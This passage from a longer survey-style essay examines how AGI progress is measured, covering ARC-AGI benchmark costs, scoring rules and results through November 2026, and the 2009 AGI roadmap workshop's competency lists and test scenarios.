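Chollet's main formula omits computation, which became a practical problem on 20 December 2024, when ARC Prize published results for a preview of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o, from earlier that year, had scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that OpenAI asked for tests at two levels of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering. The main results came from 100 semi-private puzzles, which ARC Prize does not publish.

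| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Samples (separate attempts) per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle, as later revised | $26 | $4,560 |

On 400 public puzzles, the model scored 82.8% at the lower setting and 91.5% at the higher one. The higher setting used about 172 times as much computation and scored about 12 points higher on the semi-private puzzles. It produced about 43 million words per puzzle, more than a child hears by age three, according to an estimate quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*.

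ARC Prize considered the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks, but not AGI. It noted that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training puzzles, and that nobody had tested a version without this training. The scores therefore don't show how much of the result came from test-time compute and how much came from relevant training data.

The dollar figures are also uncertain, because OpenAI had not set a price for the model. The original figure for the lower setting was $6,677 for the 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each, as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) recorded. For the higher setting, ARC Prize first estimated about $3,400 per puzzle. In March 2025 it switched to the prices of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, which raised the estimate to as much as $30,000 (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle*).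 In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro prices, which gave $4,560. These three estimates for the same run differ by a factor of almost nine. OpenAI's later prices did not resolve the uncertainty, because the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version, which scored only 41% at its low setting, as The Decoder reported.

After the run, ARC Prize required reported results to include efficiency, with cost per puzzle as a first approximation of it. Its leaderboard now plots scores against cost. For a time it showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, which excluded o3-preview's higher setting.

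### How far costs have fallen

In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that this is 390 times cheaper than o3-preview's higher setting, but they attribute most of the drop in cost to making fewer attempts at each puzzle. o3-preview's lower setting supports this explanation, since it made fewer attempts and cost only $26 per puzzle.

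By February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0% at $1.88, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had reached 84.7% at $0.17. Gemini 3 Flash beat o3-preview's lower setting by nine points at about 1/150 of the cost. Fewer attempts can't explain all of the difference in cost, because the lower setting made only six. The rest could come from better reasoning, cheaper hardware, lower profit margins or more training on similar puzzles.

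The survey puts the human cost at $0.30–0.60 per puzzle, assuming one to two minutes' work at median wages. It concludes in one place that even the most efficient frontier models cost 20–40 times as much as a person, and in another that AI systems in general cost 10–100 times as much. The first range fits GPT-5.2 Pro, but Opus 4.6 costs only about three to six times as much as a person, and Gemini 3 Flash costs less than a person. Gemini 3 Flash also scores higher than the average individual, whose score the survey puts at 76%. Opus 4.6 also costs less than a person if the human cost is instead taken to be the $5 per puzzle that ARC Prize says it paid its human testers.

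Vahdati and colleagues report a much larger gap in energy. A brain running at 20 watts for two minutes uses 2,400 joules, and they estimate that AI systems use six to seven orders of magnitude more. This can't be right for the cheap models. A million times 2,400 joules is about 670 kilowatt-hours, which would cost roughly $67 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while an Opus 4.6 attempt costs $1.88 in total. The human figure also leaves out the energy the brain used while growing up. Running a 20-watt brain for 20 years takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, five million times as much as two minutes of puzzle-solving. A comparison that includes this energy would also have to include the energy used to train the model.

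### Counting only actions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists data, time, computation and risk as things that could be counted, then makes what it calls the "opinionated decision" to combine them all into the number of actions. An action is any move that affects the game, so reasoning steps and calls to software tools don't count. This measure penalises trying moves blindly, and it allows people and machines to be compared directly because each move counts the same for both.

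If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)².

A system that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore scores 25% rather than 50%, and one that needs 100 scores 1% rather than 10%. A score of 1% shouldn't occur in the official tests, though, because they stop a system after five times the human median number of actions. A system that needs more than that gets nothing for the level, so the lowest score for a completed level is about 4%.

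Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1 to 5, which sum to 15. Suppose a system matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5. It earns full credit for the first two levels and a quarter of the credit for the next two, so its score is (1 + 2 + 0.75 + 1) / 15, or about 32%. A separate cap limits the game score to the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15.

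ARC Prize describes the cap on each level's score inconsistently. The paper's formula squares 1.15, which allows a score of 1.32, while its text and the ARC Prize documentation give a maximum of 1.15. Under the formula, a system that reaches the cap on the first four levels could take 68% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100% for the game, compared with 20% more with a maximum of 1.15.

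The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by first-time players who completed it, or the higher of the middle two counts if the number of players is even. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the baseline was originally the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize changed it in April 2026 because one lucky early choice could distort the standard. A score of 100% still doesn't represent an average person, since players who fail a level don't affect its baseline. On the 25 public games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

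In *momom2's Shortform*, a pseudonymous critic argues that the rule is close to a binary test of whether a system matches the best humans, because it penalizes slower systems and hides the advantage of much faster ones. The critic is right about faster systems, since the cap is meant to limit credit for speed, but overstates the penalty for slower ones. A system that takes 20% more actions than the baseline still scores 69%, and the baseline is now the median successful player rather than one of the best.

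A bigger limitation is that the score doesn't count thinking between actions. A system could build a model of the game and try out a million moves in it before making one real move, without lowering its score. People's thinking wasn't counted either, but they had at most 30 minutes per game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, while its listed runs cost between about $17,000 and $48,000. That is roughly $315 to $875 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers at most about $20 per game. More thinking doesn't always cost more, however. In one set of runs, Astra cost $48,090 at medium reasoning effort and $26,098 at maximum effort, because at maximum effort it finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer calls to the model.

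The number of actions also doesn't account for what the system learned beforehand. Practice on similar games could reduce the number of actions a system needs without making it a better learner. ARC Prize therefore aims to keep systems specially prepared for the benchmark off its official leaderboard, which partly brings back the question of which training data should count.

### Choosing what to count

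| Unit | What it compares fairly | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of relevant information | Any two learners, in principle | Computation, and nobody can calculate the bits |
| Words or tokens | Models that learn from similar text | Other senses, and what evolution supplies |
| Dollars | Ways of getting a job done at today's prices | Most of what the learner needed beforehand |
| Energy | The physical cost of one task | Training and growing up, unless someone adds them |
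| Actions | Exploration of an unfamiliar environment | Thinking and earlier training |

Any ranking of people against models by these units involves a contestable choice, because neither side does at least as well as the other on every measure. People need far fewer words and, on the survey's figures, less energy per puzzle, but the best models can now use fewer actions, and some cost less per puzzle. Two models with the same training data and amount of computation are easier to compare, because the disputed quantities are the same for both. For people and models, the right unit depends on the question. An employer choosing who should do a task needs to know the price, while a researcher comparing how well they learn has to decide when the learning began.

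## What ARC-AGI results show about general intelligence

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its benchmarks are meant to measure the "residual gap" between current systems and that standard, using tasks that people can learn quickly but machines can't yet. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this gap a moving target by definition, which is why ARC Prize keeps publishing new versions. It has released two since the original puzzles, and by November 2026 the strongest models had nearly closed the gap on both.

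### What ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 added

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the coloured grids but required longer reasoning. A puzzle might require applying several rules in sequence, or working out what a shape symbolises. People took about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with about 30 seconds for one from the original test.

The ARC-AGI-3 games come without instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell. Early levels introduce a game's rules, and later levels combine them. The designers left out words, numbers, recognisable pictures and even conventions such as green for "go".

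ARC Prize calibrated ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 on members of the public. More than 400 people tried the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten people attempted each puzzle, and that at least two people solved each one in the final set. For ARC-AGI-3, 486 people tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level. The final benchmark has 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private for competitions.

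When ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, it announced, "Humans score 100%." This means that at least two people could finish each game, because ARC Prize removed or reworked any game that didn't meet that standard. It doesn't describe any individual player's score. The rule isn't very strict. If 30% of the public could finish a game, the chance that at least two of ten testers would do so is about 85%. Six or more people finished many of the games, but people still completed only 42% of their attempts on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

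### The score history

The table shows the main steps in the scores, taken mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*, a list that runs to 20 November 2026.

| Benchmark | Date | System | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | Best model at the time | 3.0% | ARC Prize |
| | June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | ARC Prize |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | ARC Prize |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | OpenAI, later also ARC Prize |
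| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | ARC Prize |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize, after rescoring |
| | 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | ARC Prize |
| | 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | ARC Prize |
| | 29 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, different settings | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
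| | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | ARC Prize |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | ARC Prize |

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, 0.37%. Opus 4.6 took first place when ARC Prize later rescored the results against the median successful player. Progress was slow at first. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The large gains came between July and September.

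Part of the rise reflects changes in the harness, the software around a model during a test that controls what the model can remember and reuse between steps. The list doesn't show which harness produced each score, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is close to the result with the Provider Adapter harness and far from the result with the Standard one. The scores near 100% from October and November may therefore not be comparable with those from July.

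### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's system to preserve the model's reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. It also shortens the record of a long session (compaction) so the model can keep using its earlier work.

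ARC Prize published the score and the total cost at each level of reasoning effort. The table gives four of these levels, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapter score | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
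| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |

More reasoning helped greatly with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". A plausible explanation is that a model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out much of the game again from its notes, and extra effort partly makes up for the loss.

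The adapter score is fairer for comparing models with people, because human players remembered their thoughts from one move to the next and the adapter comes closer to those conditions. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, since they all get the same interface. The widely repeated comparison sets Astra's 99.9% with the adapter against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. When both use the Standard harness, the rise is smaller but still large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

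Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. According to R&D World, these figures come from the maximum-effort run with the adapter and cover only the levels that Astra completed. ARC Prize observed Astra writing down the games' mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track what was happening.

OpenAI revised five published metrics after the launch, according to Constantin. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, citing Fortune, reports that a draft sent to news organisations gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, while the live announcement gave 99.9%. OpenAI also changed Astra's reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed the shifting numbers to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests with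 slightly different settings to get the highest score.

That criticism is weak for the ARC-AGI-3 figure. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's table, one at maximum effort and the other at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better result. The two results differ by less than one of the 55 games, each worth about 1.8 percentage points. The choice of harness matters far more, changing the maximum-effort score by about 36 points.

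OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, describing the model as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". In an ARC Prize post quoted by Live Science, he wrote that Astra represented meaningful progress towards generalization but that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The two statements are compatible only if a model can match humans on the benchmark without matching them at learning.

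### From a high score to general learning ability

An argument from a high ARC score to general intelligence, in Chollet's sense of efficient skill acquisition, needs three premises:

1. The tasks are new to the system.
2. Solving them requires learning on the spot.
3. A system that can learn these tasks on the spot can learn other things in the same way.

ARC Prize keeps its test games hidden and says they therefore "can't be memorized". Hiding the games makes it unlikely that a model has seen the answers, although ARC Prize accepts a small risk of leaks from the semi-private set because it has to send those games to companies' servers. But a developer can make a model familiar with a type of puzzle without access to any of the hidden examples, just as a person can learn how crossword clues work by solving other crosswords.

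ARC Prize believes that developers have trained models on puzzles resembling those in its first two benchmarks. Its paper describes how a developer could do this. A model generates new puzzles in the same style, solves them and checks the answers, and the developer then trains it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating these steps could produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover most of the kinds that might appear in the test, so the model would need little or no learning while taking it. The o3-preview run had already raised a simpler version of the problem, since OpenAI had trained that model on public ARC puzzles.

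Models receive ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. As direct evidence, the paper also reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving one. This is the correct code for ARC, but the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. The model had evidently learned the format well, whether or not Google trained it for the test on purpose.

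For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the private games deliberately different from the public ones. It also had a rule for keeping the games different from one another: two games were probably too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined. This rule resembles a comparison of Kolmogorov complexity, but it excludes only near-duplicates. For example, if two games each need a 100-line solution and share 80 of those lines, a program for both would need 120 lines. That is 40% shorter than 200, so the games would pass as distinct despite sharing most of their solution.

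Claude Opus 5 is a useful test case because Anthropic developed it after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public. ARC Prize attributed the model's 30% score to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes weaker gains on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't identify what data Anthropic used. The results come from one person's benchmark, but learning during the game can't easily explain how Opus 5 stated the rules before its first move.

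A high score is still meaningful if the system was trained on similar tasks, but part of what the test measures as learning may have happened during that training. Chollet's formula would count that part as priors.

The best programs in a 2025 preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 made progress without working out the rules as a person would. The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the picture, and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up built a map of the states it had visited. Both tried as many actions as they could to find a solution, an approach the benchmark's scoring rule penalises. ARC Prize also aimed to reject levels that a player acting at random would win more than once in 10,000 tries, except for some easy opening levels.

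Astra's low action counts are therefore good evidence that it worked out how the games behaved instead of finding solutions by chance. They don't show how much it had to learn, since a system that already knew the common mechanics of puzzle games would only need to recognise which ones each game used. Its score of 96.7% with reasoning effort set to "none" is consistent with such prior knowledge, but also with an ability to learn new rules without much deliberation.

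A specialised program can score well on ARC without being able to do anything else. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The network solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. One survey gives roughly 76% as the average person's score on ARC-AGI-1. Nobody would call the network generally intelligent, since its designers built it around the structure of the grids.

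A large language model is not specialised in this way, so its score is better evidence of generality. But even then, success on one version of ARC has been a poor predictor of success on the next. GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness explains part of this drop. In November 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small showed the same pattern, scoring 96.5%, 81.7% and 2.55% on the three versions. If scoring 80% or 90% on ARC-AGI-2 had shown a general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks, these models should have done much better on ARC-AGI-3, whose games require only the same kinds of core knowledge.

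The step from ARC-AGI-3 to real-world tasks is even larger. In its games, nothing outside the grid matters, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Nothing changes while the player thinks, and people can usually finish within 20 minutes. Running a business or caring for a patient has none of these features. On AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete business processes across several applications, Astra scored 41.4%, according to OpenAI figures reported by Live Science. Its score on Artificial Analysis's general index was no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These tests also measure knowledge and reliability, so the results don't refute Astra's gains in learning, but they are a reason not to treat its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 as evidence that it can acquire any human skill.

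### From a low score to the absence of AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks seem better suited to ruling out AGI than to confirming it. ARC Prize's definition requires AGI to be able to acquire any skill a human can, so a system that can't learn even one such skill isn't AGI. But no set of successes could prove that a system is AGI, because there would always be other skills to test.

A low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the model itself, rather than the test setup, caused the failure. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which seemed to be a clear failure by a model that did advanced mathematics. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, asked how such a model could solve fewer than one in ten games that ordinary people can beat. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness, which discarded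 the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% with reasoning retained and compaction switched on. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The overall scores aren't exactly comparable, since 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8% while the title claims a tripling, and OpenAI ran the test itself. But the result for that game shows that failure under the official settings didn't establish that the model was unable to learn it.

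Help undermines a result when it supplies a strategy that the model should have learned itself. ARC Prize found that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a special harness and 97.1% with one that Duke University researchers had designed using a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% either way, because the harness's strategy suited only some games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet told OpenAI that general settings available to all its customers were fair, but that harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format were not. Keeping a model's own reasoning adds no human insight into the games, so OpenAI's objection to the official score was reasonable.

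A system can also score low because it succeeds slowly. The score squares the ratio of human actions to the system's actions, so a system that finished every level with 3.6 times the baseline number of actions would get about 7.7%. It would fall short of ARC Prize's definition, which requires human efficiency, but it would still be able to learn every game. Alberto therefore misreads 7.8% as fewer than one game in ten.

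Comparing a model with "100%" for humans exaggerates the gap too. A person who completed 42% of the games at the baseline pace would score 42% plus partial credit for unfinished games. By this rough estimate, Opus 5's 30% was much closer to an ordinary person's score than to the 100% that ARC Prize advertised, though the estimate is based on the easier public games. But the scores of under 1% in March were good evidence that the models, as tested, were not AGI by ARC Prize's definition, because even the best models could barely make progress in games that many people finished in minutes. Those scores did not show whether the models met definitions based on economic value, which a system could meet without being good at unfamiliar games.

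### A warning of AGI, or a moving goalpost

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Semafor reported that ARC Prize said the test would warn when true AGI arrived. Chollet more cautiously said that rapid improvement in the scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Less than six months later, a model scored 99.9%, and ARC Prize said this did not prove the model was AGI. To anyone who had taken the launch claim literally, this looked like changing the standard after a model had met it.

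ARC Prize has a good defence against the charge that it changed its standard after seeing the result. Kamradt wrote that ARC Prize had made clear at launch that saturating the benchmark would not be proof of AGI. In its March paper, ARC Prize had already described the gap as a moving target that would require new versions. Earlier still, *ARC-AGI-2 overview with François Chollet* (2025) stated that these benchmarks measure incremental progress and that high scores on them do not show that a system is AGI. The rule changes during 2026 also made the test easier for machines, because ARC Prize relaxed its human baseline and began publishing scores from harnesses that preserve a model's reasoning.

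The defence weakens the claim that the benchmark can warn of AGI. If a system can get a perfect score and still be far from AGI, the public can't conclude from a perfect score that AGI has arrived. At most, the score shows that one known obstacle is gone. ARC Prize could reasonably say that its tests detect important changes in what models can do, as ARC-AGI-1 did when reasoning models appeared, but that claim is more modest than the one Semafor reported.

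ARC Prize's approach also leaves open when the series should end. Its definition suggests stopping when nobody can find new tasks that people learn easily and machines do not, but designers might fail to find such tasks either because none exist or because they have run out of ideas. As of 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's results covered only the first three versions, and GPT-6.2 had scored 100.00% on the third. Without harder tasks that people can still learn, the series can't measure how far the strongest models remain from ARC Prize's standard.

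## Lists of human competencies as a roadmap to AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test one ability, learning unfamiliar tasks. Some members of the early AGI research community tried a broader and less exact approach. They listed what a human-level mind can do, then looked for tests that would require all of it. The community began holding its own conferences in 2008, according to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*.

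After a workshop at the University of Michigan in October 2008, Laird, Wray and colleagues wrote in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* that none of the definitions Legg and Hutter had collected gave practical guidance for comparing existing systems. In their view, no single task or domain defines human-level intelligence. They expected a range of abilities even within one domain, so a system with some competence in chess should be able to play the game, teach it, comment on a match and invent variants. They also rejected the Turing test, partly because it offers no intermediate goals.

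### The 2009 workshop

In October 2009, Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised a workshop at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap to AGI. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel et al., 2012) sets out the results. Its twelve authors included Sam Adams of IBM, the developmental psychologist Matthew Schlesinger, the logic specialist Stuart Shapiro, and Joscha Bach, who still denied in 2026 that existing systems were AGI.

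The meeting's participants could not agree on a definition of general intelligence, and at first they had neither a starting point nor a destination for the roadmap. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account from the following week, attributes this to ignorance of how intelligence works. Intelligence might rest on a few powerful principles or be "a huge kludge of random techniques". The participants also disagreed about what to develop first. Researchers who worked with robots or deep learning often wanted to start with perception and movement, while those who worked with logic preferred language and inference. In AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, 21 people at that year's AGI conference similarly disagreed about whether a machine would first pass a Turing test, finish third grade or do Nobel-level science.

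The group did adopt a practical goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, which was to build a system that can learn, and be taught, to do most of the jobs people do for pay. They modeled the route to that goal on human development from birth to adulthood. Their map has Jean Piaget's stages of individual development on one axis and Lev Vygotsky's ideas about learning from other people and from cultural tools on the other. They placed tests on the map as landmarks but set no order for them, to avoid favoring anyone's preferred sequence.

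### The fourteen areas

Adams and colleagues list 14 areas of competence, which they divide into 73 smaller ones.

| Area | Some of what it includes |
|---|---|
| Perception | Vision, touch, smell, sensing one's own posture |
| Actuation | Physical skills, tool use, navigation |
| Memory | Working memory, memory of events, memory of procedures |
| Reasoning | Induction, deduction, reasoning about causes |
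| Attention | Visual, auditory and social attention |
| Communication | Speech, gestures, diagrams, learning a language |
| Social interaction | Cooperation, competition, appropriate behaviour |
| Learning | Learning by imitation, from reward, through dialogue, by experiment |
| Planning | Tactical, strategic and social planning |
| Emotion | Perceiving, expressing and controlling emotion |
| Motivation | Setting subgoals, deferring gratification, altruism |
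| Modelling self and others | Self-awareness, working out what others believe |
| Building and creation | Constructing objects, forming new concepts, verbal invention |
| Quantitative ability | Counting, simple arithmetic, measuring with simple tools |

They call the list intuitive rather than rigorous, and they care more about the habit of consulting some such list than about its contents. They think that without one, researchers too easily pick tasks that suit the limitations of their test environment.

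### What a test environment has to be like

The environments themselves also had to meet conditions, which the group adapted from Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*. There are eight:

- The environment is complex, with varied objects that interact and have internal structure.
- It changes, and it is open, so the agent can't rely on a fixed library of objects and events.
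- Patterns that matter to the task occur on several timescales.
- Other agents affect how well the agent does.
- Tasks can be complex, diverse and new.
- The interactions between agent, environment and tasks are complex but limited.
- The agent has limited computing resources.
- The agent exists continuously over a long period.

The conditions exclude narrow systems such as chess programs. Chess has an opponent, but its pieces and rules never change, so a program like Deep Blue can have them all built in.

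Laird and Wray derived twelve requirements for the agent's design from these conditions. The first was a fixed structure for all tasks. Adams and colleagues replaced it with the rule that new tasks need no reprogramming, so that a system could change its own structure as it develops. Most of the other requirements concern knowledge. The agent must be able to hold a large and varied body of it at different levels of generality, including beliefs that don't depend on what it currently perceives. The last requirement is that the agent learns incrementally while it works. A language model whose weights stay fixed after training meets this requirement only as far as it can use its notes and the text in its context window.

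Laird and Wray thought the twelve requirements were necessary for human-level intelligence but not yet sufficient. Adams and colleagues wrote that the criteria were probably neither necessary nor sufficient.

### Why one test was not enough

Goertzel (2008) thought it fairly easy to tell when a machine has reached human level but much harder to judge how far along it is, a point he repeated in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014). Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) explain the difficulty most fully in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* They suppose that a general mind needs ten components working together, and that it is badly impaired with eight and can hardly do anything with six. They also make the stronger assumption that for any particular task, a much simpler special-purpose program outperforms the six components. If both are true, a narrow program will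 beat a half-built general mind on every intermediate test, and the scores will be little help in judging who is closer to AGI.

Goertzel and Wigmore admit that they have not proved their hypothesis. It is also convenient for developers without impressive results, since it implies that they may still be on the right path. Large language models have since improved gradually on many kinds of task at once, which fits badly with the idea that a mind hardly works until it is nearly complete. One could defend the hypothesis by denying that language models are partly built general minds, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

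The roadmap proposed testing many abilities together. Each scenario combines a set of tasks, an environment and assumptions about how the system interacts with that environment. The tasks for each scenario should together cover all 14 areas. In the coffee scenario, for example, following a pointing hand to the kitchen tests communication, and getting there without hitting a pet tests actuation. Realising that it has knocked on the wrong door tests the system's social interaction, and knowing that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't tests its physical reasoning.

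A long list of tasks has a weakness that Adams and colleagues called the "big switch statement". A developer could write a separate program for each task and add a selector that picks the right one. They therefore recommended a few dozen related and fairly broad tasks in an environment that developers don't know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool rather than a particular one. They added that even the separate programs would have to be able to learn, since many of the competency areas involve learning.

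They also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a system that did well on tasks from 25% of the areas, in several scenarios, would represent interesting progress. At 50% the progress would be very substantial, and at 90% its creators could claim to be "almost there".

The rule depends heavily on how one divides the list. A system that succeeded in every area except actuation, and so could not pick up a cup, would cover 13 of 14 areas, or 93%. If the four parts of actuation counted as separate areas, the same system would cover 13 of 17, or 76%. The rule also treats partial coverage as a sign of partial progress, which is hard to reconcile with Goertzel and Wigmore's argument, although Goertzel co-wrote both papers.

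### The scenarios and current systems

The article describes six scenarios, and its map adds Nilsson's employment goal as a seventh.

In the video-game scenario, a system must learn to play games its developers have never seen, using only the picture, the sound and a controller. The games range from something simpler than Pong to three-dimensional ones such as Half-Life. ARC-AGI-3 descends from this idea, and the near-perfect scores of late 2026 suggest that the strongest models can handle the simple end of the range. But its games pause while the player thinks, so the scores don't show whether models can handle fast games with moving three-dimensional scenes. Adams and colleagues also didn't say how many kinds of game would be enough.

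The reading scenario is easier to judge because schools already have the tests. A system works through the grade-school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the children. The early books are picture books, so the system must match the characters in the text to those in the drawings and recognise an action from a single pose. Later it must critique books, looking for misinformation and considering whether they could be better. Models that answer university-level science questions should pass most of the written assessments, though this is an inference from harder tests, not a result of running the curriculum. Humans would still need to mark the critiques.

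Story comprehension requires a system to translate stories between media, for example by reading a story and retelling it as a film sequence, or by watching a cartoon and describing it in words. Current AI systems can do versions of both, but Adams and colleagues set no standard for how much of the story must be preserved. They suggested comparing machines with children on the same material, which would at least provide a standard.

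The preschool scenario is too loosely defined to settle whether a system has passed. A robot or virtual character moves between activities such as building with blocks, playing with balls and acting, and should show thinking "qualitatively" similar to a young child's. Some of the individual tasks are precise. In one, Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is in the room, then moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves, and the agent must say where Sam will think it is. Psychologists have used puzzles like this for decades, so a language model may reproduce the answer from its training text. Training text is less helpful for a task in the robot version, in which a teacher bends the robot into a pose and the robot has to stand up straight and then return to the pose.

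Training data causes more trouble for the school scenario, in which an agent joins a real high-school class as a figure on a large screen. The agent should start from basic concepts and work through the textbook, using the methods it teaches to solve harder problems. A model pretrained on the whole subject can solve the last chapter's problems on the first day, so the test can't show the progress it was designed to measure. Classmates would also rate the agent socially, and researchers would check whether its presence helped or hindered the other students' learning. Good exam results don't settle either question. Goertzel later proposed a harder version, quoted in MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns a degree.

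The coffee test is the most precisely specified. It comes from a 2007 interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the workshop's version, the robot knocks at the door, explains itself to a householder who knows nothing about robotics, and enters once invited. It finds the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, makes the coffee to the householder's taste, and serves it in another room. The robot may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

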